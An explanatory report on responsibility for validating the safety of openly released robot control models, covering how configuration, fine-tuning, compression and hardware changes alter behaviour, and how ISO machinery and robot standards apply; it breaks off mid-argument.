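# Responsibility for validating the safety of openly released robot control models

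## Open robot control models and the parties who handle them

An open robot policy is a trained model that controls a robot's movements and whose weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone may download. Research groups and companies have published many of them since 2024. Other firms train these models further for their own robots and tasks, then deploy them, sometimes near people. Someone then has to show that the robot will not hurt those people. That could be the developer who trained the model, the manufacturer who built the robot, the integrator who combined the two or the operator who runs the installation, but often none of them has built or even inspected the whole system.

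### From camera image to motor

The commonest design is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write such a policy as

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \quad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \quad A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

The input $o_t$ at time $t$ consists of camera images $I_t$, a written instruction $\ell_t$ ("put the mug in the box") and readings $q_t$ from the robot's joints. The output $A_t$ is a chunk of the next $H$ actions. Each action is a small target, such as a position for every joint or for the gripper. The bar means "given", so the model defines how probable each possible chunk is for a given input, and the software picks one.

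A VLA starts as a vision-language model, which has already learned from the web how pictures relate to text. The developer then trains it on recordings of robots doing tasks, mostly with a person steering. In *OpenVLA* (2024), one component cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, and another converts those lists into a form the language model can take as input. The language model, which has 7 billion parameters (learned numbers), then produces actions much as it would produce words. Later models such as π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, attach a separate module that starts with random numbers and refines them over several steps into a smooth chunk of actions. Because the starting numbers are random, two runs from the same image can produce different movements.

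The robot's controller drives the motors towards each target in turn. Kadam and Parsa list 73 milliseconds of computing per chunk for π0 on one desktop graphics card, with control at up to 50 actions a second. While the robot works through a chunk, its movements are based on pictures taken before the chunk began. Forty actions at 50 a second last 0.8 seconds, long enough for a person to reach across a table. The weights do not determine how many actions the robot carries out before it uses new pictures. In *XPolicyLab* (2026), a common software interface that connected 42 robot policies by August 2026, the program on the robot's side sets this number, and whoever adapts the policy writes or configures that program.

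Most VLAs also use only current input. Kadam and Parsa explain that long histories take a lot of computation to process, and that a model trained on them can learn to rely on cues unrelated to the right action. Without a history, an object disappears from the model's input when someone covers it with a sheet of cardboard.

### What a download contains

When Physical Intelligence (2025) released π0 on 4 February 2025, it put the code and weights in a public repository named openpi. The repository holds the base model and several further checkpoints (saved sets of weights) that the company had already adapted to common research robots. It also has example code for running the model and code for fine-tuning, which means training the published weights further on a particular robot or task. NVIDIA's robot model *GR00T-N1.6-3B* is a 6.57-gigabyte download. It includes the weights, a licence of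 about four kilobytes, a privacy statement and a short explainability file, which is part of the model card, the document where a developer describes a model's use, tests and limits.

A working policy also needs normalisation statistics, which are small, easily overlooked tables that convert between the model's scaled numbers and the units of a given robot. *pi0.5 base*, a user's copy of a later Physical Intelligence model, includes two extra files of these statistics, each for a different dataset. The files are 2,049 and 3,464 bytes.

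An open release leaves out nearly everything physical. The arm, gripper, camera mounts and emergency stop come from elsewhere, as do the controller's speed and force limits for the particular installation, and the developer cannot specify who will be standing nearby. Adopters also rebuild a good deal of software. According to *XPolicyLab*, teams repeatedly rewrite image preparation, action conversion and the control loop, and silently change conventions such as camera names, colour channel order or gripper scaling. With the common interface, the time needed to connect one representative policy fell from more than five hours to two, and to thirty minutes with a coding agent's help. This helps research, but it also means that a firm can have a robot moving before anyone there has thought much about the people around it.

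### The main releases

OpenVLA, released in June 2024, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. At the time, most people who downloaded such models worked in laboratories. π0 followed in February 2025, NVIDIA's GR00T N1 in March and SmolVLA in June. SmolVLA has only 0.45 billion parameters, small enough for a consumer graphics card, and its training data came from 481 datasets shared by hobbyists and researchers. The openpi repository has since added π0.5, a successor to π0.

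Releases came faster in 2026. According to Kadam and Parsa, LingBot-VLA appeared in January and was trained on about 20,000 hours of robot data. The electronics maker Xiaomi released Xiaomi-Robotics-0 in February, and *OpenWAM* (2026) lists it among its references as an open-source model with real-time execution. Xiaomi open-sourced Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on 5 August, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026).

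The newest releases are mostly world-action models, which predict future video frames together with the actions. Black Forest Labs, better known for image generation, released the 7-billion-parameter *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) on 22 September. The video-generation company Runway made Praxis-1, which has 27 billion parameters, available on 11 November. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports success in 46.2% of 1,200 attempts on RoboLab-120, a benchmark that NVIDIA runs, compared with 42.9% for FLUX 3 Action and 28.0% for π0.5. Even the best of these models failed more than half the time, which is one reason adopters fine-tune.

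NVIDIA's next model, GR00T 2, may need only a few demonstrations to learn a task. Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, a post on the company's blog, reports an average success rate of 95% across 50 tasks after five demonstrations of each. NVIDIA introduced the model at a robotics conference on 9 November and listed it among its open models in a press release of 1 December. The weights were due in December, and Maldonado (2026), in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre*, reported in mid-November that they still had no licence.

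Developers have also changed how they present these models to users. Physical Intelligence called its 2025 release an experiment and told readers that π0 "may or may not work for you". Fourteen months later NVIDIA (2026) released GR00T N1.7 as "factory-floor ready", with a commercial licence for production work in material handling, packaging and inspection, but also labelled it "Early Access". Outsiders have less information about this model than they had about OpenVLA. Kadam and Parsa point out that NVIDIA documented N1.5, N1.6 and N1.7 only in release notes, not papers, so nobody can check the data and evaluations to the usual standard. A licence to use a model in a factory is not evidence that the model is safe there.

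### Developer, robot maker, integrator, operator

The developer trains a model and publishes its weights. The robot maker builds and sells the hardware with its basic controller. The integrator combines the robot, tool, policy and surroundings into a working installation. The operator is the business or person that runs the installation, normally the employer in a workplace.

One firm can hold several of these roles. Standard Bots, which makes a six-axis industrial arm, did part of an integrator's job when it ran Praxis-1 on the arm before the public release. Docca writes that Foxconn is applying GR00T 2 to factory automation for server manufacturing. If Foxconn installs those robots in its own plants, it is both integrator and operator. Physical Intelligence developed π0 for its own robots, and it also does some integration when it works with partners to customise its models for particular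 uses.

More than one party can also hold the same role. Someone fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 for a pair of YAM arms (a make of light research robot) on a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, then posted the result on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on a page headed *GR00T N1.7*. Because they trained and published weights, they also count as a developer. A firm that downloads this version is using a model with two developers, who may never have been in contact.

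### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer can choose who runs its model until it publishes the weights. Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) reports that in September the company was testing the model with three named partners, each on its own hardware, "to ensure both efficacy and safety", and planned to close any gaps before general release. In November Runway put the weights online under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use. Anyone could then run Praxis-1 on any robot arm, around any people, without telling Runway.

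Developers can see little of how people use their models after release. The Hugging Face page for NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5 3B* showed 3,704 downloads in a month, 41 fine-tuned versions and 13 adapters (small files of extra weights that modify a model). But it lists only the versions and adapters that people chose to upload and link, so it would not show a version that runs only on a warehouse computer, or an accident there. Physical Intelligence asks users to send feedback by email or through GitHub, the site that hosts its code, and depends on them to do so.

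If the developer finds a dangerous fault after release, it can publish a warning and corrected weights and delete the old file, but it cannot make anyone install the correction or recall the copies. Some copies are in other people's public accounts. For instance, *pi0-base PyTorch checkpoint* is an unofficial conversion of π0 into another file format, and a firm that started from it might never open the developer's own page. The publisher of a free download also lacks the ownership records that a car maker can use in a recall.

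A developer that keeps its model on its own servers, rather than publishing the weights, can log requests, cut off a customer, or replace the model for everybody overnight. An integrator may still prefer downloaded weights for a safety reason, because they stay as they are until their holder alters them, whereas a hosted model can change after the integrator has tested it. Runway's own case for open weights is that hardware developers can "run, inspect and adapt" the model on their own terms. Publication gives whoever holds a copy control over the version, but little information about what the training data left out or where the model tends to fail. The developer is far more likely to know both, which is a reason not to leave all the checking to the holder.

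### Verification, validation and a packing cell

Verification checks that a system meets its written specification, while validation checks that it is safe and fit for its intended use. A system can pass verification and fail validation because the specification may leave out something needed for safety or the intended use.

Robot-learning documents use the word "validation" loosely. *XPolicyLab* uses it for checking the code that connects a policy to a robot. The steps are a check of configuration files, a dry run without a robot or simulator, and then connection to a supported environment. The first two steps are useful as verification. In machine learning, "validation" often means measuring a model's error on data held back from training. The validation status given for the YAM fine-tune is the average squared error on one held-out episode in an open-loop test, which compares predicted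 movements with recorded ones without the policy moving anything. Neither kind of validation assesses whether anyone could get hurt.

In a hypothetical case, an integrator buys an industrial arm, downloads an open robot policy with 4 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on 300 demonstrations. The integrator then installs the system in a warehouse, where it packs boxes beside two workers at a table that sometimes has a box cutter on it. The policy's developer, the robot maker, the integrator and the warehouse company that operates the cell are four separate firms.

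Little in this example is unusual. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) reports that most vision-language models inside VLAs have 2 to 4 billion parameters, and NVIDIA lists packaging among the uses for GR00T N1.7. Recording 300 demonstrations at one minute each takes five hours, within the 1 to 20 hours that Physical Intelligence found sufficient for a variety of tasks. The YAM fine-tune was trained on box packing, among other tasks. However, its uploader places operation near people out of scope unless the robot has a hardware emergency stop and enforced limits on workspace and torque. That condition applies to the invented cell, where two workers stand right beside the arm.

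Suppose the integrator's specification requires the arm to put the right item in the box in 95 of 100 attempts. The integrator runs the attempts, counts 97 successes and has verified the cell. Validating it would also require examining what the arm does in the other three attempts and how it behaves in the successful ones. If a cutter lies among the goods with its blade out, and the arm picks it up, swings it past a worker's forearm and then packs the right item, the attempt still counts as a success.

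Each of the four firms knows something relevant to that cutter. The developer knows what kinds of objects its training data contained, but has never seen this table. The robot maker knows how fast the arm moves and how hard it pushes, but sold it before anyone had chosen a gripper or considered that it might hold a blade. The integrator knows what the 300 demonstrations contain, but if nobody left a cutter on the table during recording, they don't show what to do about one. The warehouse company knows that its workers leave cutters lying around, but may not know that this matters to the software.

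## The object being validated: weights, executable policy or robot application

If a supplier tells the warehouse company that "the model was tested", the test could have covered the weights, the executable policy or the whole robot application. A good result for one of these may provide very little evidence about the others.

The developer fixes the weights at release, and anyone can check a copy by computing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The executable policy is the weights plus the processing and controller settings that turn model output into physical motion. The integrator chooses most of those settings, though some are the developer's defaults and others come with the robot maker's controller. The robot application is the robot with its tool, workpiece, task and software, as installed for one intended use. The integrator finalizes it at handover, but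 the operator keeps changing it afterwards, sometimes by accident, such as when a cleaner knocks a camera.

Nobody tests weights alone, because weights do nothing until software feeds them images and a robot carries out the result. The developer of the packing cell's model tested its own executable policy, on its own robot or in a simulator. The integrator's 97 successes in 100 attempts came from a different executable policy. The box cutter is part of only the application, so neither test covers it unless someone put a cutter on the table.

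### The executable policy

Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, defines the executable policy as five parts:

$$\Pi_{\text{exec}} = (f_\theta, \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{Z}, \mathcal{U}_k, \mathcal{C})$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the learned model with weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the processing that prepares images and instructions for it. $\mathcal{Z}$ is the scaled form in which the model outputs actions. The unnormaliser $\mathcal{U}_k$ converts those scaled numbers into physical units, using statistics that a label $k$ selects, often the name of a dataset. $\mathcal{C}$ holds the controller conventions, such as the control rate, which gripper value means "closed", and how many actions of a chunk the robot carries out. An action reaches the robot in this order:

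$$a_t = \mathcal{C}(\mathcal{U}_k(z_t)), \quad z_t \sim f_\theta(\mathcal{I}(h_t))$$

The history $h_t$ is everything the policy has received up to time $t$, and $z_t$ is the scaled output that the software draws from the model.

Two deployments are executable-equivalent if they give every possible physical action the same probability after every admissible history:

$$P_1(a \mid h) = P_2(a \mid h) \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ and every history } h$$

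Here $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the probabilities under the first and the second deployment.

The definition compares probabilities rather than single movements because many of these models are partly random. It is also strict, since a single history with different probabilities breaks equivalence. Tai uses the definition to prove that identical weights do not guarantee identical policies. If two deployments differ only in the label $k$, and their statistics turn the same scaled output into different physical actions, they are not equivalent, even though the hashes of their weights match.

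Equivalence concerns only the commands, not their effects. Two cells could issue the same commands while one gripper holds a sponge and the other a blade. An integrator who shows that a cell runs the developer's executable policy has shown that the developer's tests are relevant, but still has to find out what the commands do in that cell.

### Wrong normalisation statistics

For each axis of movement $i$, a common kind of statistics file stores a low value $q_{01}$ and a high value $q_{99}$, the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements in the training data. The model outputs a number $z_i$ on a scale where 0 stands for the low value and 1 for the high one, and the unnormaliser computes

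$$\mathcal{U}_k(z)_i = q_{01,i}^{(k)} + z_i\,\big(q_{99,i}^{(k)} - q_{01,i}^{(k)}\big)$$

Some axes, often the gripper's, skip this conversion. If someone loads the wrong file $w$ in place of the correct file $c$, every converted axis is off by

$$\Delta_i = \big(q_{01,i}^{(w)} - q_{01,i}^{(c)}\big) + z_i\Big[\big(q_{99,i}^{(w)} - q_{01,i}^{(w)}\big) - \big(q_{99,i}^{(c)} - q_{01,i}^{(c)}\big)\Big]$$

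The first bracketed term shifts the movement, and the second stretches or shrinks it. The formula doesn't include the model, so anyone with the two files and some sample actions can compute the error before the robot moves.

Suppose the packing arm's correct range along one horizontal axis is −0.02 to 0.02 metres per step, the wrong file has −0.05 to 0.05, and the model outputs 0.9. The correct step is −0.02 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.016 metres, but the wrong file gives −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.040 metres. At ten steps a second, the arm moves at 0.40 metres a second instead of 0.16, unless the controller enforces a lower limit. At two and a half times the speed, the same moving mass has more than six times the kinetic energy if it hits a forearm. An output of 0.5 means zero movement under both files, so the error wouldn't show while the arm stood still.

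Tai tested such mix-ups in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks for a robot arm. For each suite of tasks (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long), Tai took 30 recorded demonstrations, converted them to scaled form with the correct statistics, and then converted them back with either the correct file or one that someone might plausibly copy by mistake from a related experiment. The simulator then replayed the movements from the same starting state. Tai counted only demonstrations that still succeeded after conversion with the correct file.

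| Suite | Correct statistics | Substituted statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 28 of 28 | 2 of 28 with the Long file |
| Spatial | 26 of 26 | 0 of 26 with the Long file |
| Object | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 with each of four files |
| Long | 23 of 23 | 0 of 23 with two files, 1 of 23 with a third |

Even with the least harmful substitute file, only 8 of 28 replays on Goal succeeded. Tai also shifted the statistics gradually from the correct Goal values toward the Long ones. A quarter of the way there, 17 of the 28 replays succeeded, and halfway, 7 did. The substitute files didn't change the gripper's conversion, so the failures came from how the arm moved and turned.

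These results come from replays in a simulator, where no model chose the movements and nothing corrected them along the way. A running policy takes new pictures as it moves, and might correct some of the error or make it worse. Tai did not run a closed-loop test or use a physical robot, and does not present the numbers as failure rates for real machines. The numbers also count missed tasks, not collisions. The replays do show that a wrong statistics file alone can turn a successful movement into a failed one.

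### Fine-tuning and compression

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and can make the policy much worse at tasks it had already learned. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on ten simulated tasks until it succeeded in 90.8% of attempts, then fine-tuned it on two block-stacking tasks. It succeeded in 93% of attempts at the new tasks, but its success rate on the original ten fell to 16.6%, and on six of them to zero.

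The same group tested π0.5 on a physical two-armed ALOHA robot. With the published weights, the robot moved toward the right object in 70% of attempts with new objects but never grasped one, probably because its gripper and overhead camera differed from those in the model's training data. After fine-tuning on 30 demonstrations of picking up a green cube, the policy could grasp, but it moved toward the right object in only 40% of attempts because it had come to rely more on the picture than on the instruction.

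Garg and colleagues repaired much of this by mixing in recordings of the original policy's own attempts, which brought the ten older simulated tasks back to 70.6%. On the physical robot, however, the repaired policy sometimes picked up an object it had just put down correctly, because no training recording showed the scene after a successful placement. In the packing cell, a worker could already have both hands in the box when the robot reaches for the object again.

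Fine-tuning on the integrator's 300 demonstrations may also change the behavior the developer measured. For example, if a robot running the published weights tended to slow down near hands, it may not do so with the fine-tuned weights. The integrator cannot simply retest everything, because users of π0.5 have neither its training data nor a list of the tasks it learned.

Integrators also compress weights, because the computers that fit on a robot have little memory. Jabbour, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Don't Run with Scissors* that OpenVLA does not load on one common 16-gigabyte board. They pruned the model by setting half of the weights in the pruned layers to zero. Success on simulated tasks fell from 85.2% to zero, but the share of episodes with a safety violation, such as a collision or an unsafe movement of an object, rose from 33.4% to 46.4% with one pruning method and 51.6%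 with another.

At least 18.6% of the uncompressed model's episodes were both successful and unsafe, since the two rates (85.2% and 33.4%) add up to 118.6%. Jabbour and colleagues also tried adding back a compact approximation of the lost weights. Average success across the four LIBERO suites recovered only from 3.6% to 40.4%, but the increase in unsafe episodes shrank from 13.6 percentage points to 1.5.

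The effects of milder compression are harder to notice. In *From Inference Efficiency to Embodied Efficiency*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed 5% of π0's weights. Success on one benchmark fell by only 0.2%, but the gripper's path became 46.2% longer. When they instead stored π0's weights at four-bit precision, success fell from 92% to 90.2% and their measure of jerky motion rose by 19.5%. A test that only counts packed boxes would pass both versions, but a person beside the arm might well care that it now moves through more of the space between them.

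For the same reason, a recovered success rate is weak evidence that the original behaviour has also been recovered. *SPAR* (2026) reports that further training raised a heavily pruned policy's success rate from 84.55% to 93.45%, but the policy could still move differently from the unpruned one.

Anyone who redistributes weights can tamper with them, so an integrator needs to know where a copy came from and whether its hash matches the developer's.

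### Control rate and delay

An integrator can change the robot's motion without changing the weights, by altering the controller's timing. In the worked example, each step specifies a distance to move, so running the controller at twenty steps a second instead of ten doubles the arm's speed if the motors can keep up.

In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how such changes affect task success. They varied eleven properties of the robot and its set-up, each at five levels of severity, and ran nine models for 500 episodes per condition. The models had been trained at 20 control steps a second. When run at rates from 5 to 100 steps a second, π0.5 averaged 84.6% success, down from 96.9%, and Cosmos Policy, a model adapted from a video generator, averaged 41.9%, down from 97.3%. Extra training on altered images did not help OpenVLA here. A version with that training scored 65.3%,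 and a version without it scored 66.1%.

The computer running the model also affects how the robot moves. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) measures delay as the number of whole controller steps between a picture and the actions based on it. At 50 steps a second, π0's 73 milliseconds of computing per chunk of actions amount to three steps. A speed-optimised OpenVLA needed 321 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU, which would be sixteen steps. If the software simply switches to each new chunk when it arrives, the motion becomes jerky, and much more so with longer delays.

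No single setting suits every model. In *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, Hwang, Seo and Won (2026) shortened the run of actions that two policies carried out before taking new pictures. The success rate rose by 5.4 percentage points for π0.5 and fell by 24.9 for X-VLA, another open policy. A dropped network connection can also affect the result. *XPolicyLab* treats a restart of the computer running the policy as fatal to the current attempt, because the restarted program has lost its record of earlier steps.

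### New grippers and moved cameras

The packing cell's integrator will almost certainly use a different gripper from the developer's. Hwang and colleagues tested the effect of changing the gripper in simulation, using published weights for five policies. With the gripper used in training, the policies succeeded in 96 to 116 of 120 attempts. With three industrial grippers, no policy succeeded in more than 30 attempts, and one policy failed every attempt with one of the grippers. The industrial grippers were capable of the task, since each could lift the bowl when a script guided it.

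They then changed the gripper's appearance and mechanics separately. When the simulator drew an industrial gripper over the original one but left the mechanics unchanged, X-VLA succeeded in 0 of 100 attempts and π0.5 in 2. GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 72 with the new appearance, but its successes fell from 94 to 29 when the mechanics changed and the images still showed the old gripper.

In that last case the executable policy, in Tai's sense, had not changed. The same pictures would produce the same commands, but the commands now moved a longer gripper with a different shape. A check of hashes and statistics files would find nothing wrong, and only a test with the new gripper would reveal the problem.

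Grip strength is also set outside the weights. These policies only command the gripper to open or close, and the force is a setting on the gripper. The manufacturer of one of the three grippers rates it at 140 newtons, and a user can turn it down to about 20. How hard the packing arm would squeeze a worker's finger therefore depends on a setting that the developer did not know.

Swapping the arm but keeping the gripper affected the four policies that use a wrist camera less, and they lost at most 19% of their successes. OpenVLA, which has no wrist camera, fell from 96 to 37. *One Policy, Many Embodiments* (2026) reports that replacing one two-armed robot with another, in the same scenes and with the same camera positions, cut a policy's success rate from 88.66% to 35.0%.

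Moving a camera can impair a robot control model as much as changing the gripper. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the external camera's position, angle and field of view in simulation. *RoboSeed* (2026) and *ΔWAM* (2026) used the same benchmark for newer models.

| Policy | Source | Success with the usual view | Success with a changed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Fei and colleagues | 76.5% | 1.1% |
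| π0 | Fei and colleagues | 94.2% | 15.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant | Fei and colleagues | 97.1% | 59.7% |
| ABot-M0 | *RoboSeed* | 96.75% | 65.67% |
| ΔWAM | *ΔWAM* | 98.2% | 60.9% |

The newer models do much better than OpenVLA and π0 did, yet still fail in more than a third of attempts. Small changes can cause failures. When Hwang and colleagues turned the external camera by 2 degrees, X-VLA's successes fell from 116 to 101 out of 120. At 10 degrees, it succeeded only 10 times. Across the eleven changes Cui and colleagues tested, average success fell from 93.2% without changes to 91.4% at the mildest level, 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the most severe. One of those changes was to the size of the gripper's pads, which wear down in ordinary use.

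Some of these problems take little effort to find and fix. In tests by Hwang and colleagues, turning the robot's base by 15 degrees cut π0.5's successes from 108 to 25. Six short test movements were enough to measure the error, and a correction based on them raised successes to 110 without retraining.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators. *Colosseum V2* (2026) compared simulated and physical robots on five tasks and found that simulation captured the overall trends but not the exact success rates. Most of these experiments also measure only task completion, not whether a failing arm stopped in mid-air or swung across the table. They are good evidence that an earlier test no longer describes the robot's behaviour, but much weaker evidence about whether the new behaviour is more dangerous.

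### Are these just configuration errors?

An obvious objection is that the weights were not at fault. Somebody loaded the wrong statistics file, an integration mistake like wiring an emergency stop backwards. On this view, the remedy is more careful integration, and the developer's tests remain valid.

Tai replies that the objection assumes a fixed policy from which the configuration has departed. If a setting changes the physical action, it is part of the policy, and a reviewer who checks only the weights has approved something that does not by itself determine how the robot moves. Tai adds that such a mismatch can be found by calculation before the robot moves, so a deployment should come with a manifest that records the weights' hash, the statistics file and the other settings.

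The reply seems right about what needs checking, but it doesn't settle who was at fault. An integrator who copies the wrong file has still made a mistake, whether or not the file counts as part of the policy.

The objection is weaker for the other changes, because most of them are not mistakes. Customers pay integrators to fit a suitable gripper and fine-tune the model for the task. (Whether a later change also counts as a "substantial modification" under EU machinery law is a separate matter.) Even careful work does not always reproduce what the developer tested. Hwang and colleagues found that the settings stored with one set of π0.5 weights made the robot carry out 50 actions at a time, while the documented number was 10. The documented setting gave 97.75% success and the stored one 91.25%. For OpenVLA, they reached the published score only after matching two details of the simulation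 that the original paper omits. Without them, the same weights scored 20 percentage points lower.

An integrator who relied on the stored π0.5 settings would be running a different policy from the one that produced the published score, without having made any identifiable error. The integrator's tests can likewise stop applying to the robot the operator is running. If the warehouse company remounts a camera six months after handover, the integrator's 97 successes were recorded with the old camera position, and the integrator may never hear that it changed.

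## Safety functions, and whether a learned policy can perform one

Moving a camera can change how a robot behaves, so any proof of safety based on the robot's behaviour easily goes out of date. Machinery engineers usually rely instead on devices that slow or stop the machine near people, and they show that these devices work whatever the task software does. If the devices can prevent every serious injury the arm could cause, the integrator of the packing cell would not need to predict what the open robot policy will do.

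### Design, safeguards, instructions

The general method comes from ISO 12100, a standard for all kinds of machinery from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The designer first defines the machine's limits, which cover its purpose, who will be near it and how people might foreseeably misuse it. The designer then lists the hazards and estimates each risk from the severity of the possible harm and its likelihood. Likelihood depends on how often people are exposed, how often the dangerous event occurs and whether someone could get out of the way. After reducing a risk, the designer repeats the assessment, because the fix can create a new hazard.

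ISO 12100 requires the designer to first try to remove the hazard by design, then add safeguards against what remains, and only then rely on instructions and warnings, which it calls information for use. For the box cutter, safe design could mean boxes that arrive open, so that nobody needs a blade, or a suction gripper too wide to seal on a cutter. A safeguard could be a scanner that stops the arm when a person comes close. Information for use could be a sign telling workers to keep cutters off the table, which protects them only when they follow it.

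### How reliable a safety function must be

A safety function reduces a risk, and its failure would increase it. The scanner and the stop it triggers form one such function. ISO 13849-1, the main standard for safety functions in machine controls, grades their reliability by performance level (PL), from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range of hourly rates of dangerous failures, which leave the function unable to act when needed.

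| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to one failure, at the worst rate allowed |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

The times assume that the function runs day and night. The designer can choose the level from a chart in the standard, based on whether the injury could be permanent, whether people are exposed often, and whether they could usually avoid the harm. In the packing cell, a blade could sever a tendon and the workers stand there all shift, but they could probably pull away from a slow arm, so the chart gives level d. If they could not, it would give level e.

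Engineers calculate these rates from the known failure rates of parts, the number of parallel channels and the share of faults that self-tests catch. The rates cover random hardware failures, such as a relay whose contacts weld together. For mistakes in design or software, the standard relies on written specifications, reviews and testing. A neural network's failure to detect a gloved hand is closer to a design or software mistake, because nothing has broken and the network may well miss the hand again in a similar picture.

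An open robot policy cannot qualify for a performance level this way. Its developer trained it to imitate task demonstrations, so a reviewer has no written rule, such as "stop when a hand is within half a metre", to check the weights against. Benchmarks count failed tasks rather than dangerous failures, but policies fail tasks far too often for their results to suggest fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours.

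### Robot, application and cell

ISO revised its two safety standards for industrial robots in February 2025. ISO 10218-1:2025, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*, treats the robot as an incomplete machine. It covers the arm, its controller and the means of programming it, and is mainly the robot maker's concern. The new edition sorts robots into two classes with different functional safety requirements and includes a test of the maximum force of Class I robots. It also covers how to measure stopping time and distance, which an integrator needs later.

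ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), or ISO 10218-2:2025, covers the completed machine. That means the robot application and the cell around it, which also includes the safeguards and the space they protect. The open robot policy fits most naturally as the application's task program, which puts it in the part of the work that integrators do. (What the law requires of them is another matter.)

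Neither part uses the term "collaborative robot". ISO explains that "only the application can be developed, verified, and validated as a collaborative application", and contrasts a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, with a box of paper tissues, which is larger but harmless. The same arm could carry either, so the warehouse company can infer very little about whether the packing cell is safe from a seller calling the arm a "cobot".

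Part 1 of the ISO standard also excludes hazards from loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal or acid, so somebody has to consider them for each application. This is manageable in conventional automation, because a feeder presents the same part thousands of times and the integrator knows what the gripper will hold. What the packing arm picks depends on the image and the instruction, so its load is harder to predict.

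### Keeping a distance

One of the two main protections near people is speed and separation monitoring. Sensors measure how far away a person is, and the robot slows or stops before the two can meet. The method appears in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people. ISO moved most of that specification into Part 2, which now has a mandatory annex on the separation distance. In the 2016 form, the distance is a sum of six terms:

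$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

$S_h$ is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped. $S_r$ is how far the robot moves while the system reacts, and $S_s$ is how far it moves while braking. $C$ allows for a body part that reaches past the sensor's field before the sensor detects anyone. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a safety-rated function (one with an adequate performance level) keeps the packing arm below 1.0 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds to brake at a steady rate. The scanner sweeps parallel to the floor at shin height. If nothing measures an approaching person's speed, the integrator must assume the person walks straight at the robot at 1.6 metres per second.

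| Term | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| $S_h$, person's movement | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| $S_r$, robot while reacting | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| $S_s$, robot while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| $C$, reach past the scanner | assumed | 0.85 |
| $Z_d$, error in person's position | assumed | 0.10 |
| $Z_r$, error in robot's position | assumed | 0.02 |
| $S_p$ | sum | 1.86 |

The arm must begin to stop whenever someone is closer than 1.86 metres. The robot's own movement accounts for only 0.25 metres of this, so slowing it down has a limited effect. At 0.16 metres per second, with a braking time of 0.1 seconds, the distance is still 1.31 metres. The two packers stand right beside the arm, so with this protection alone it would hardly ever move while they were at work.

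A better sensor would help more. The scanner detects a worker's shins, but an arm can reach across the table well before the legs get close. If a camera system could track hands reliably and bring $C$ down to 0.10 metres, the original distance would shrink to 1.11 metres. This shorter distance is one commercial reason for putting AI into the safety function itself.

### Limiting the force of contact

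The other protection is power and force limiting, which permits contact but keeps it mild. ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes clamping, where the robot traps a body part against something, from a brief impact after which the body part can move away. Its pressure limits come largely from tests in which researchers pressed a probe against healthy adults until it began to hurt. The force limit is 140 newtons for a clamped hand and 160 for a clamped forearm. Brief impacts may reach twice the clamping limit on most of the body, but not on the face or skull.

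For an impact, the specification treats the body part as a mass on a spring. If the spring absorbs all the energy of the collision, then ½μv² = F²/2k, and the highest permissible speed is

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_H} + \frac{1}{m_R}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $F_{\max}$ is the force limit, $k$ is the stiffness of the body part, and $m_H$ is its effective mass. The robot's effective mass, $m_R$, is half the mass of its moving parts plus the load. For a forearm, the specification gives $m_H$ as 2 kilograms and $k$ as 40,000 newtons per metre. If the packing arm has 20 kilograms of moving parts and carries a 2-kilogram load, $m_R$ is 12 kilograms and μ is 1.71 kilograms. With a force limit of 320 newtons, the arm may move at up to 1.22 metres per second where it could strike a forearm that is free to recoil.

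The integrator then has to measure the force and pressure of contact. A typical instrument has a spring as stiff as the body part, a soft cover in place of flesh, a force sensor and a film that records pressure. The integrator drives the robot into it at the planned speed, at each place where the robot seems likely to hit or trap someone. With a scripted program, the integrator can list those places from the programmed path. A learned policy may take a different path each time, so the test has to cover the worst speed, posture and load that the safety functions allow.

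The measurements must also include the gripper. The one mentioned earlier is rated at 140 newtons, so running it at full force already reaches the limit for a clamped hand.

### Why the policy might not need to be trusted

These protections support a simple argument for leaving the policy out of the safety assessment:

1. A robot that stays within suitable limits of speed, force and space cannot seriously hurt anyone.
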